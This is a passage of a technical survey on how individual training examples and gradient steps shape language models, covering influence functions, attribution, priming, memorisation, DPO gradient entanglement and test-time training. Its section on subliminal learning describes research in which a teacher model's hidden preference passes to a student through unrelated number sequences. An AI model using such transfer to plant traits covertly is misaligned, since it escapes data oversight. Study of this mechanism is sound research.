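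An example can also be important without changing the average prediction much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to a small set of points and looked for the most influential one. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made networks with different seeds disagree much more. The usual LDS, which averages retraining results over seeds, would give little weight to the second point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that compare variances or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

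To predict such changes, they train the model several times and estimate, for each run, how its parameters would have moved without the example. They calculate this shift, $r$, along with training. Averaged over random batches, each step changes it to

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{n}\, g_z(\theta_t)$$

The recursion describes the same effect as MAGIC but runs forwards. It needs a separate calculation for each training example, which can then be used for any query, while MAGIC needs one calculation per query, which covers all training examples.

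Once $r$ stops changing, the two terms with $\eta_t$ must cancel, so $Hr = g_z/n$. If the Hessian is invertible, this gives the influence function, $r = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_z$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for training that settles into a local minimum with a suitably decreasing learning rate. Their theorem allows the loss to have many minima and the Hessian to have flat directions, but it doesn't cover the part of $r$ along those directions. In a small regression network, predictions from the two methods reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect.

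The proof justifies influence functions better than the original argument, which relied on convexity, but it applies to long training runs, and language model training often stops much earlier. The experiments used only small networks that predicted the strength of concrete or classified digits, so they do not show how well the approach predicts distributions of language models.

### Replacing the inverse Hessian with sampling

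If trained models are samples from a distribution, one can estimate influence from how losses vary together across the samples. The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues (2026) does this with parameters sampled near those of the trained model. Suppose that the probability of the parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\, L(z_i, \theta)\Big)$$

so that parameters with a lower training loss are more likely. Differentiating the average loss on a query with respect to the weight of $z$ gives

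$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L(q, \theta)]}{d w_z} = -\text{Cov}\big(L(q, \theta),\, L(z, \theta)\big)$$

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the samples, giving $z$ more weight lowers the loss on the query. The formula contains no Hessian, so there is none to invert. Sampling takes gradient steps with added noise, and at each sampled point we only need to run the model on the examples and record their losses.

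For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, this distribution is normal with mean 4 and variance 1/4. The covariance between the losses on the 10 and on the query value 2 is −2.97, so the method predicts that removing the 10 lowers the query's average loss by 2.97. The influence function predicted a drop of 3. The two predictions differ slightly because the covariance depends on the curvature of the two losses as well as their slopes. When the samples are close enough together that only the slopes matter, and the loss is roughly quadratic, the covariance becomes $\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$.

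In a neural network, unrestricted sampling could reach different minima. A penalty on the distance from the trained parameters keeps the samples nearby and plays the same role as damping, so the user still has to choose a constant that affects the scores.

Sampling also adds noise. With 1,000 independent samples, two unrelated losses typically have a correlation of about 0.03 by chance. Among a million unrelated training examples, the highest chance correlation would be around 0.15, which could easily exceed the true correlation for an example with a small effect.

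### One example or a group

All these tests predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores, but real effects often don't add up. In the example with four numbers, removing only the 1 raises the query's loss by 2.5, and removing only the 2 raises it by 1.6. Removing both raises it by 8.1, about twice the sum, so even perfect leave-one-out scores would underestimate the effect of removing the pair. The mismatch is more extreme for a paragraph that occurs twenty times in the training data.

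A high LDS provides little reassurance about such cases. Removing a random 1% of the training data will almost never remove all twenty copies, so the test rarely measures the effect of losing them all.

The largest study of this question, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026), is about diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Dai and Gifford asked how much a generated image would change if one part of the training data had been missing, whether that part was a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They generated the image again without each part in turn, keeping the random noise the same, and recorded the largest change.

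Retraining once for every part would have been impossible, so they built models from which they could remove data exactly. They had described the technique earlier in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). It trains several networks separately on overlapping portions of the data and averages their outputs. With four networks, for instance, each of six images can be assigned to a different pair. Switching off the two networks that trained on an image removes its influence. Every other image has a different pair, so at least one remaining network has seen it. The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of networks, and 20 networks would be enough for 184,756 images.

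Dai and Gifford trained 24 such models on training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. This held whether they measured differences in pixels or in content, although the fit was looser for content. For one output of a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the most similar training image was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the output largely unchanged.

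The effect doesn't seem to come from averaging several networks. Dai and Gifford also retrained ordinary diffusion models from scratch without each image in turn, 1,282 models in all, and found smaller changes with 1,024 training images than with 256. The effect also doesn't arise only because one image is a smaller share of a larger data set. When they divided images of digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, the changes still shrank as the data set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

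They conclude that attributing an output to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for current commercial image generators. This is an extrapolation, since some of those models train on around a billion images. It also has exceptions, because large models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. The groups of digits were also chosen at random, so the result doesn't rule out a large effect from removing images that share a feature.

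Dai and Gifford suspect that the cause is redundancy in the data, since many images contain the features the model needs. If so, the same should happen in language models, which they did not test. Removing duplicates might then make outputs easier to attribute, because fewer other examples could replace a missing one.

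## What one training update writes into the weights

An attribution score estimates how much an example mattered to an output, but it doesn't describe what the model learned from the example. The gradient is much more detailed. In each layer, it is a sum of outer products, with one pair of vectors for each token, so researchers can examine a handful of vectors instead of millions of entries.

### Translating a gradient into words

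Katz and colleagues examined these vectors in the MLP layers. An MLP layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and can be viewed as thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an input vector in the first matrix and an output vector in the second. The dot product of the neuron's input vector with the layer's input determines the neuron's activation. The layer adds up the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

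A gradient step on a prompt changes each neuron's input vector by a combination of the layer's inputs $x_i$, one for each token of the prompt, and each neuron's output vector by a combination of the error signals $\delta_i$. All these vectors have the same dimension as the model's hidden state, so a method called the logit lens can translate them into tokens. It multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix, as if the vector were the final hidden state, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

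The error signals have a simple starting point. If $u_k$ is the row of the output matrix for token $k$ and $t$ is the target token, the error that reaches the final hidden state is

$$\sum_k p_k u_k - u_t$$

A gradient step subtracts the error, so it adds the target's vector and partly removes the vectors of the tokens the model predicted. A transformer's skip connections carry the same error back to every earlier layer, where other terms are added to it. Because the step subtracts the error, the words it adds to the second matrix are the ones with the lowest logit lens scores.

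Katz and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" and computed the gradient for the answer "Paris". In layer 14, the input at the word "for" translated as "Team", and the input at "plays" as "football" and "golf". "Paris" and "Copenhagen" were among the lowest-scoring tokens for the error at "for". In Llama 2, "Barcelona" was among the highest-scoring tokens for the corresponding error. It was the model's original answer, and the update would make it less likely.

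In 100 such edits, the target was consistently among the lowest-scoring tokens in the error at the last prompt token, in most layers. The first few layers were harder to interpret, possibly because the logit lens works poorly there. Most prompt tokens contributed almost nothing to the gradient. In GPT-2 XL, the large contributions came from the sentence's subject in the early layers and from the last token around the second quarter of the layers.

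### Imprint and shift

Suppose that the model takes one step on a single token and then processes the same input $x$ again. If $e_j$ is the error at the input to neuron $j$, the neuron's dot product with $x$ changes by

$$-\eta\, e_j\, \|x\|^2$$

because the step has added or subtracted a copy of $x$. Katz and colleagues call this the "imprint". It makes some neurons respond more strongly to this input, and others less.

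The second matrix determines what the layer then outputs. The step changes the output vector of neuron $j$ by $-\eta\, a_j \delta$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. On the next pass the layer multiplies this change by $a_j$ again, so with the activations unchanged, its output moves by

$$-\eta\, \|a\|^2\, \delta$$

This is the "shift". Suppose two neurons have activations 2 and 0, the error is $(-1, 0.5)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first neuron's output vector changes by $(0.2, -0.1)$ and the second neuron's stays the same. On the same input, the layer's output then moves by $(0.4, -0.2)$, which is opposite to the error. A neuron with a negative activation would push the output the same way, because its activation multiplies both the weight change and the output, so the sign cancels.

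If this account is right, we should be able to imitate a gradient step without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL, where they tried to change 1,000 facts. They ran one forward pass on the prompt, took the activations $a$ of one MLP layer at the last token, and added $\eta$ times the outer product of $a$ and the target's vector $u_t$ to the layer's second matrix. The table compares this "forward pass shift" with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer and with two established editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

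| Method | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to paraphrases | Accuracy on related prompts that should not change | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% | 103.4 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% | 93.7 |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% | 93.6 |

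The forward pass shift succeeds and fails in almost the same places as fine-tuning, which is better evidence for the account than its success rate alone. But Katz and colleagues chose the layer and learning rate that worked best on this benchmark. They also warn that such tests can fail to distinguish changing what a model knows from simply pushing its output towards a word. The drop in accuracy on related prompts suggests that some of the effect was such pushing. Their analysis also covers only plain gradient steps on single prompts and leaves out the attention layers, so it describes individual gradients better than a full training run with Adam.

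### Priming

A model can also use a newly learned word in contexts unrelated to the training text. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming, after the effect in psychology. One of their training texts associated joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

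To study the effect, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to invented claims and scrambled words. In each experiment, one text replaced one of the eight examples in every batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, while the model was otherwise training on instructions or on Wikipedia. The researchers then measured the probability of the keyword after a set of unrelated prompts $X_j$ on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". The priming score is the average ratio of the probabilities after and before learning:

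$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_j)}\right]$$

A memorisation score uses the same ratio for the keyword in its original text. Because both are ratios, a large score doesn't always mean the word has become likely. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 100.

The keyword's probability in its text predicted priming best of the eight properties that Sun and colleagues measured before training. Learning the text usually caused priming if the model gave the keyword a probability below about 0.001, and very little if the probability was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, for two sizes of PaLM 2, and for models before and after instruction tuning. Three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. There was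 much less priming on prompts with a different theme. The relation between probability and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

The cause is unknown. The first gradient step explains little, because the error on the correct token is almost the same at a probability of 0.1 (−0.9) as at 0.001 (−0.999). A more plausible explanation is that a surprising word's probability has further to rise before the model has learned it, and that its probability in other contexts rises too. Memorisation and priming did increase together over the first five steps in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama, so this can't be the whole explanation.

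Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming:

- The "stepping-stone" method rewrites a text so that intermediate descriptions lead up to the surprising keyword. On the 48 texts that had primed most, it cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.
- The "ignore-topk" method discards the largest 8% of the parameter changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut the priming score by a median of 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not make the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Gemma and Llama gave similar results.

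The first method also tests whether the keyword's low probability causes priming, since it raises that probability while keeping the content. Simpler rewrites reduced priming less, which supports the idea that the probability itself matters. The second method was discovered by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes to the weights had preserved both memorisation and priming, yet the model still remembered the text when its largest changes were discarded. Evidently smaller changes can also store the text, while priming depends mostly on the largest ones.

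### How long a batch leaves a trace

Sun and colleagues trained on each text many times, but in pretraining a model often sees a text only once, followed by billions of other tokens. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a text's effect on the model remains, without using gradients or retraining. They define memorisation as the difference between a model's performance on a text and the performance it would have had without training on it.

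Nobody can observe the second quantity directly, so they estimate it from texts that the model never trained on. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. Let $Y_c$ be the average log-probability of a group of texts at checkpoint $c$. If the model trains on a batch at step $s$, the estimate is

$$\big[Y_c(\text{batch}) - Y_{s-1}(\text{batch})\big] - \big[Y_c(\text{held-out}) - Y_{s-1}(\text{held-out})\big]$$

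Suppose the batch improves from −5,000 to −4,960 while the held-out texts improve from −5,100 to −5,070. The batch gained 40, and general progress accounts for 30 of that, as measured by the held-out texts, which leaves 10 for memorisation. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 110, but 100 of that was there from the start because the batch was easier to predict.

The method assumes that without training on the batch, both groups would have improved by the same amount on average. It also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. These assumptions are much weaker than those behind influence functions, but the result is an average for a group of texts, so it can't show which individual texts the model has memorized.

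Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. They evaluated about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints, covering the first pass through the data. Every group of texts left some trace at the first checkpoint after training on it. The trace was stronger earlier in training and tended to follow the learning rate. It then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. By the end of the first pass, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the strongest effects.

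Lesci and colleagues suggest that large steps overwrite what earlier steps stored, whereas the small steps near the end of training leave it in place. This agrees with the formula in which each later step multiplies an early step's displacement by $I - \eta H$. An earlier study of the same models instead found that a text's position in training had no effect, perhaps because it measured memorisation differently. Lesci and colleagues' checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so their "instantaneous" estimates include up to 1,000 steps of forgetting, and the true immediate effect of an update may be larger.

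The pattern was similar across model sizes. For instance, the 410-million-parameter model's profile was a good guide to the 12-billion-parameter model's. A developer who has to train on some sensitive texts but doesn't want the model to memorise them could therefore put them early in training, and test the plan on a small model first.

### Preference training and gradient entanglement

An update can also have side effects when it has two aims at once. In preference training, each example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

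$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad m = \log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)$$

where $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin $m$ before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on the margin. It falls if the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it also falls if both become less likely and the rejected one falls further.

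Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, and the first-order rule gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

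where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. The change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The margin always grows, by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, but the separate probabilities can go either way. With two parameters and $C = 1$:

| Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | Dot product | Change for chosen answer | Change for rejected answer |
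|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | +2 | +1 |

An update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's only if the dot product of their gradients is smaller than both squared lengths. Otherwise, both probabilities move in the direction intended for the answer with the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that this is often the rejected answer, in which case both probabilities fall. The opposite case, where both rise, is more worrying for safety training because a harmful answer could become more likely even as the loss improves.

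Shared words are a major cause of overlap between gradients. If two answers are single tokens that differ, their errors point in partly opposite directions and the dot product of their gradients is negative. But if the answers continue with the same words, the model has similar inputs and similar errors at those positions. Those positions add to the dot product and can outweigh the negative contribution from the one difference that matters.

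Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the correct answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients at the words "positive" and "negative" still had a negative dot product, while the gradients at some of the shared words had a cosine close to 1.

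The two probabilities also moved together when larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and with DPO both fell. Methods that add a separate reward for raising the chosen answer's probability did raise it, as the equations predict. Yuan and colleagues also propose scaling the two gradients to the same length before subtracting them. To first order, the chosen answer's probability then can't fall and the rejected one's can't rise. In the second row of the table, for example, the changes become +0.07 and −0.11. These have the right signs but are very small, because a small step can't separate the answers much when their gradients are this similar.

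### The subliminal learning theorem

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a more surprising side effect. They fine-tuned a teacher model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model with the same starting weights on those numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. They called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that helps explain it.

The theorem assumes that a teacher and a student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small gradient step on some loss, which moves it to $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_T$. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The theorem states that the student's step either has a positive component along $\Delta\theta_T$ or is perpendicular to it. If the component is positive and the step is small enough, the student also does better on the loss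 the teacher trained on, although the student never trained on that loss.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument, which has three steps:

1. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately $J \Delta\theta_T$.
2. When the student minimizes the squared difference between the outputs, its gradient step is $\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta\theta_T$.
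3. The dot product of the two changes is therefore

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, \|J \Delta\theta_T\|^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so using different texts changes $J$ and how far the student moves towards the teacher, but can't make the student move away. The teacher stepped against the gradient of its own loss, so by the first-order rule a student that moves in a similar direction lowers that loss too.

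Suppose a model has two parameters and its only output is their sum. If the teacher changes by $(3, -1)$, the output rises by 2, and the student moves along $(1, 1)$. This movement has a positive component along the teacher's change, but the student's second parameter increases while the teacher's decreased. If the teacher changes by $(1, -1)$, the output stays the same, so the student's parameters don't change.

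The proof requires the two models to share a starting point. Otherwise, the difference between their outputs also reflects everything else that differs between them, and a straight-line approximation around one gives little information about the other. Training on generated text differs slightly from the theorem's setup, because the student trains on sampled tokens rather than the teacher's full probabilities. On average, sampled tokens give the same gradient as the full probabilities, unless someone filters the samples first.

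### From one step to many

The proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student, which started with the same initial parameters, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

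The student's gradient and the gradient for classifying digits had a positive dot product in 78% of the steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. Kitkana and Arora then removed the component along the digit gradient from every step where it was positive. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The student had therefore learned to classify digits from a very weak overlap repeated over many steps. A method that weakened the overlap early in training without removing it lowered accuracy only to 49%.

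In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of network and trace the effect to the layers that both sets of outputs share. In their one-step case, the number of spare outputs limits how many independent directions of the teacher's change can pass to the student. They also explain that noise can work better than real images because it activates all parts of the shared layers, so its gradients are more likely to overlap with those for digits.

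Moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and trained the student to match only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. In small convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student showed about 41% as much confusion as the teacher. In their experiments with spare outputs, transfer also weakened once the teacher moved too far from the shared starting point, where the straight-line approximation fails.

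Researchers disagree about which training methods allow transfer in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters acquired the teacher's preference with LoRA and Adam, but not with full fine-tuning or with plain gradient steps. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient steps in a model with 160 million parameters, but only at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. The failures in the first paper may therefore be due to the learning rate, although the models also differed greatly in size.

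Tang and colleagues also tested whether the shared starting point is necessary. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a preference for an animal. They then counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column includes only those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median rise in probability |
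|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The theorem applies only to the first row, because in the other rows pretraining had already given the two models different weights before the teacher acquired its preference. Transfer was by far the strongest in the first row, but it exceeded chance in every row. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for a step towards the teacher, and some other mechanism must account for the weaker transfer between different models.

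Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the teacher's sequences with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. When the teacher and student were the same model, the randomized sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia therefore came from which numbers the teacher used rather than their order.

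## What one example does at inference

Ordinary inference does not change a model's parameters. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "train then deploy" paradigm, in which developers train the weights and then keep them fixed.

Researchers still study weight changes at inference, in three senses. Some update a model with real gradient steps on the text it is processing. Others show that a prompt has the same effect as a certain weight change, although the weights stay the same. Others take gradient steps on a text the model has just written to find out which training texts influenced that text.

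### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation is the oldest way of making real updates. The model processes a document in chunks, predicting the tokens of each chunk and taking a gradient step on the resulting loss before moving to the next with the updated parameters. Researchers record the loss before the step, so it measures predictions of text the model has not yet trained on. By the first-order rule, a step on one chunk lowers the loss on the next if their gradients have a positive dot product, which is likely for two passages from the same book.

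In 2019 Krause and colleagues applied the method to Transformer-XL, an early language model for long texts, updating all its parameters. This lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 16.4, according to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026). In 2024 Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that a model that adapted this way with a context of 512 tokens did as well as a fixed model with a context of 2,048.

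In an October 2026 paper, Saka tests the method on recent open models. The model takes one plain gradient step for every 128 tokens, changing only the output matrices of the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. The model can look back about 2,000 tokens, and its weights return to their original values before each new document. The table shows the results on the first 32,000 tokens of each book, using the best learning rate for each model.

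| Model | Type of attention | Books | Average fall in loss per token | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |

Softmax attention, the standard kind, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. For the smallest model, the loss fell on all 98 books. A fall of 0.216 means the probability of the actual next token rose by a geometric average of about 24%, although the updated weights changed by only about 0.2% of their size.

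A longer context did not have the same effect. On 20 of the books, Qwen3-1.7B had an average loss of 3.093 with a 2,000-token context and 3.091 with a 32,000-token context. With the short context and gradient steps, its loss was 2.922. Saka's explanation is that attention can copy from earlier text, while gradient steps shift all of the model's predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style. This fits the finding that updating the last quarter of the network worked best, while updating the first quarter made the loss slightly worse. But Saka ran the long-context comparison on only one small model, and a larger one might make better use of the earlier text.

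### Why hybrid models gain so little

In the hybrid models, three of every four blocks use linear attention, which summarises the earlier text in a matrix $S$ of fixed size. For each token, such a block computes a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, and updates the matrix by

$$S_{\text{new}} = S\,(I - \beta\, k k^\top) + \beta\, v k^\top$$

where $\beta$ is a step size that the block also computes. Rearranging the right side gives $S - \beta\,(Sk - v)\,k^\top$. This is a gradient step on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Sk - v\|^2$, which measures how badly $S$ predicts the value from the key. A hybrid model therefore already does something like gradient descent on every token it reads, but on a temporary matrix that belongs to the document, not on its stored parameters.

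Saka concludes that an additional gradient step has little left to add. This is plausible and agrees with earlier theory about linear attention. The evidence is a comparison between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which are the same size but come from different releases, so differences in training could also contribute to the result.

### Better prediction without recall

Lower loss on a document doesn't mean that the model has stored the document's content. To test this, Saka asked questions about documents under three conditions. In the first, the unchanged model had the whole document in context. In the second, it had only the last 2,000 tokens. In the third, the model took gradient steps through the whole document, then answered with only the last 2,000 tokens in context. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

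| Task | Whole document | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, finding hidden items in 4,000 tokens | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, finding hidden items in 16,000 tokens | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, questions about facts scattered in 16,000 tokens | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| Subject area of a US Supreme Court case | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Next citation in a court opinion | 15% | 11% | 11% |

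The updates recovered essentially none of the accuracy that Qwen3-4B had lost. The same was true of Qwen3.8-27B, but that hybrid model barely adapts in the first place, so the Qwen3-4B result is more informative. In these tests the model took one step per 512 tokens, or about eight steps for the shortest documents, and a sentence containing the answer contributed directly to only one step.

More training on a single fact can store it, but the model often fails to recall it when the question's wording or format changes. One step on a sentence stating a new fact left Qwen3-4B no better at answering a rephrased question about it. After 20 passes at a high learning rate, it could complete the original sentence every time but answered the rephrased question correctly only 50% of the time, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B answered 78% of rephrased questions correctly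 when they were formatted like the training text, but only 30% when they were in the usual chat format.

Storing 30 facts one after another also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 points of this loss came from answers that no longer followed the required format. When Saka marked the answers more leniently, the score fell from 86% to 72%, so the model's reasoning also got worse, but by less than the original 38-point drop.

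The choice of loss seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B had to sort triples of numbers by a hidden rule. After training on a sentence stating the rule, it could recite the rule perfectly but still sorted new triples no better than chance. Saka then put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgements, and trained LoRA weights to reproduce them without the prompt. The area under the curve rose to 0.83, almost the 0.84 that the model reached with the rule in the prompt.

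A similar update, made directly to the MLP weights, changed the GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points. Saka infers that the objective, not the size of the weight change, determines whether the model keeps its general ability. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because it is between one rule in an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 facts in a 4-billion-parameter one.

### Models trained to update themselves

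Dynamic evaluation updates models at inference without having trained them for such updates. Other researchers train models for these updates from the start. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) separates a model's "fast weights", which change with each text it reads, from its "slow" parameters, which stay fixed during inference. Training adjusts the slow parameters so that the changes to the fast weights are useful.

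Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, explain what goes wrong without this preparation. Suppose a model starts reading with weights $W_0$ and takes a gradient step after each token, so that it predicts token $t$ with weights $W_{t-1}$. Ordinary training chooses $W_0$ to minimize the first of these two averages, but the second is what counts at inference:

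$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_0) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. Tandon and colleagues minimize the second average directly. To do so they have to differentiate through the update steps, as unrolling methods do. They first tried this on a transformer without attention layers, which can see only the current token unless its weights carry information forward. With ordinary training, gradient steps at inference helped only slightly. When training took the steps into account, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

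Their main model has 3 billion parameters and an attention window of 8,000 tokens, and updates a quarter of its MLP layers after every 1,000 tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it had a lower average loss than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a pass key hidden in the text in only 6% of cases, compared with 99% for the full-attention model. Its window covers about 6% of such a text, so it probably found the key only when the key was still inside the window. Saka cites this work as an example of trained updates that improve retrieval, but the work's own retrieval tests show no such improvement.

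Feng and colleagues designed a simpler update for existing models. After each chunk, they change the output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer by

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta \sum_t v_t z_t^\top$$

where $z_t$ contains the activations of the layer's neurons at token $t$, and $v_t$ is a target vector built from the embeddings of the tokens that follow. The update needs no backward pass. It closely resembles the "forward pass shift" with which Katz and colleagues imitated a gradient step, but here the model also trains with the updates switched on, so it can learn to use them. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps the idea but takes the hidden state at the next position as the target.

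Feng and colleagues report that their method improved a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context. In *Select-TTT* (October 2026), Wu, Gao and colleagues found much less benefit on more realistic questions. They used LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens. They suspected that the model was writing too much irrelevant text into its weights. The benchmark marks where each answer is, so they could vary the strength of the updates separately for chunks with and without the answer. Stronger updates on the chunks with the answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while stronger updates on the other chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

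A user's documents don't have such marks, so Wu and colleagues estimate relevance from the model itself. They apply the output layer to each chunk's hidden states and measure how much probability it gives to the question's words. Relevant chunks then get larger updates, and the average update size stays about the same.

| Model | No updates | Equal updates | Updates weighted by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
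| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 33.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2% | 25.4% | 28.8% |

Qwen3-4B's gain over no updates was eight questions out of 500, and on a second benchmark both models gained only about one point. The relevance estimate is also rough. The chunk it ranked first contained part of the answer 20% of the time, about twice as often as with cosine similarity. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on long documents with questions, its accuracy rose to 35.0% without updates at inference, 35.6% with equal updates and 37.4% with weighted ones, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The weighted method also requires the question before the model reads the text, so it can't be used to store a document in advance for questions that aren't yet known.

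### A prompt as an implicit weight update

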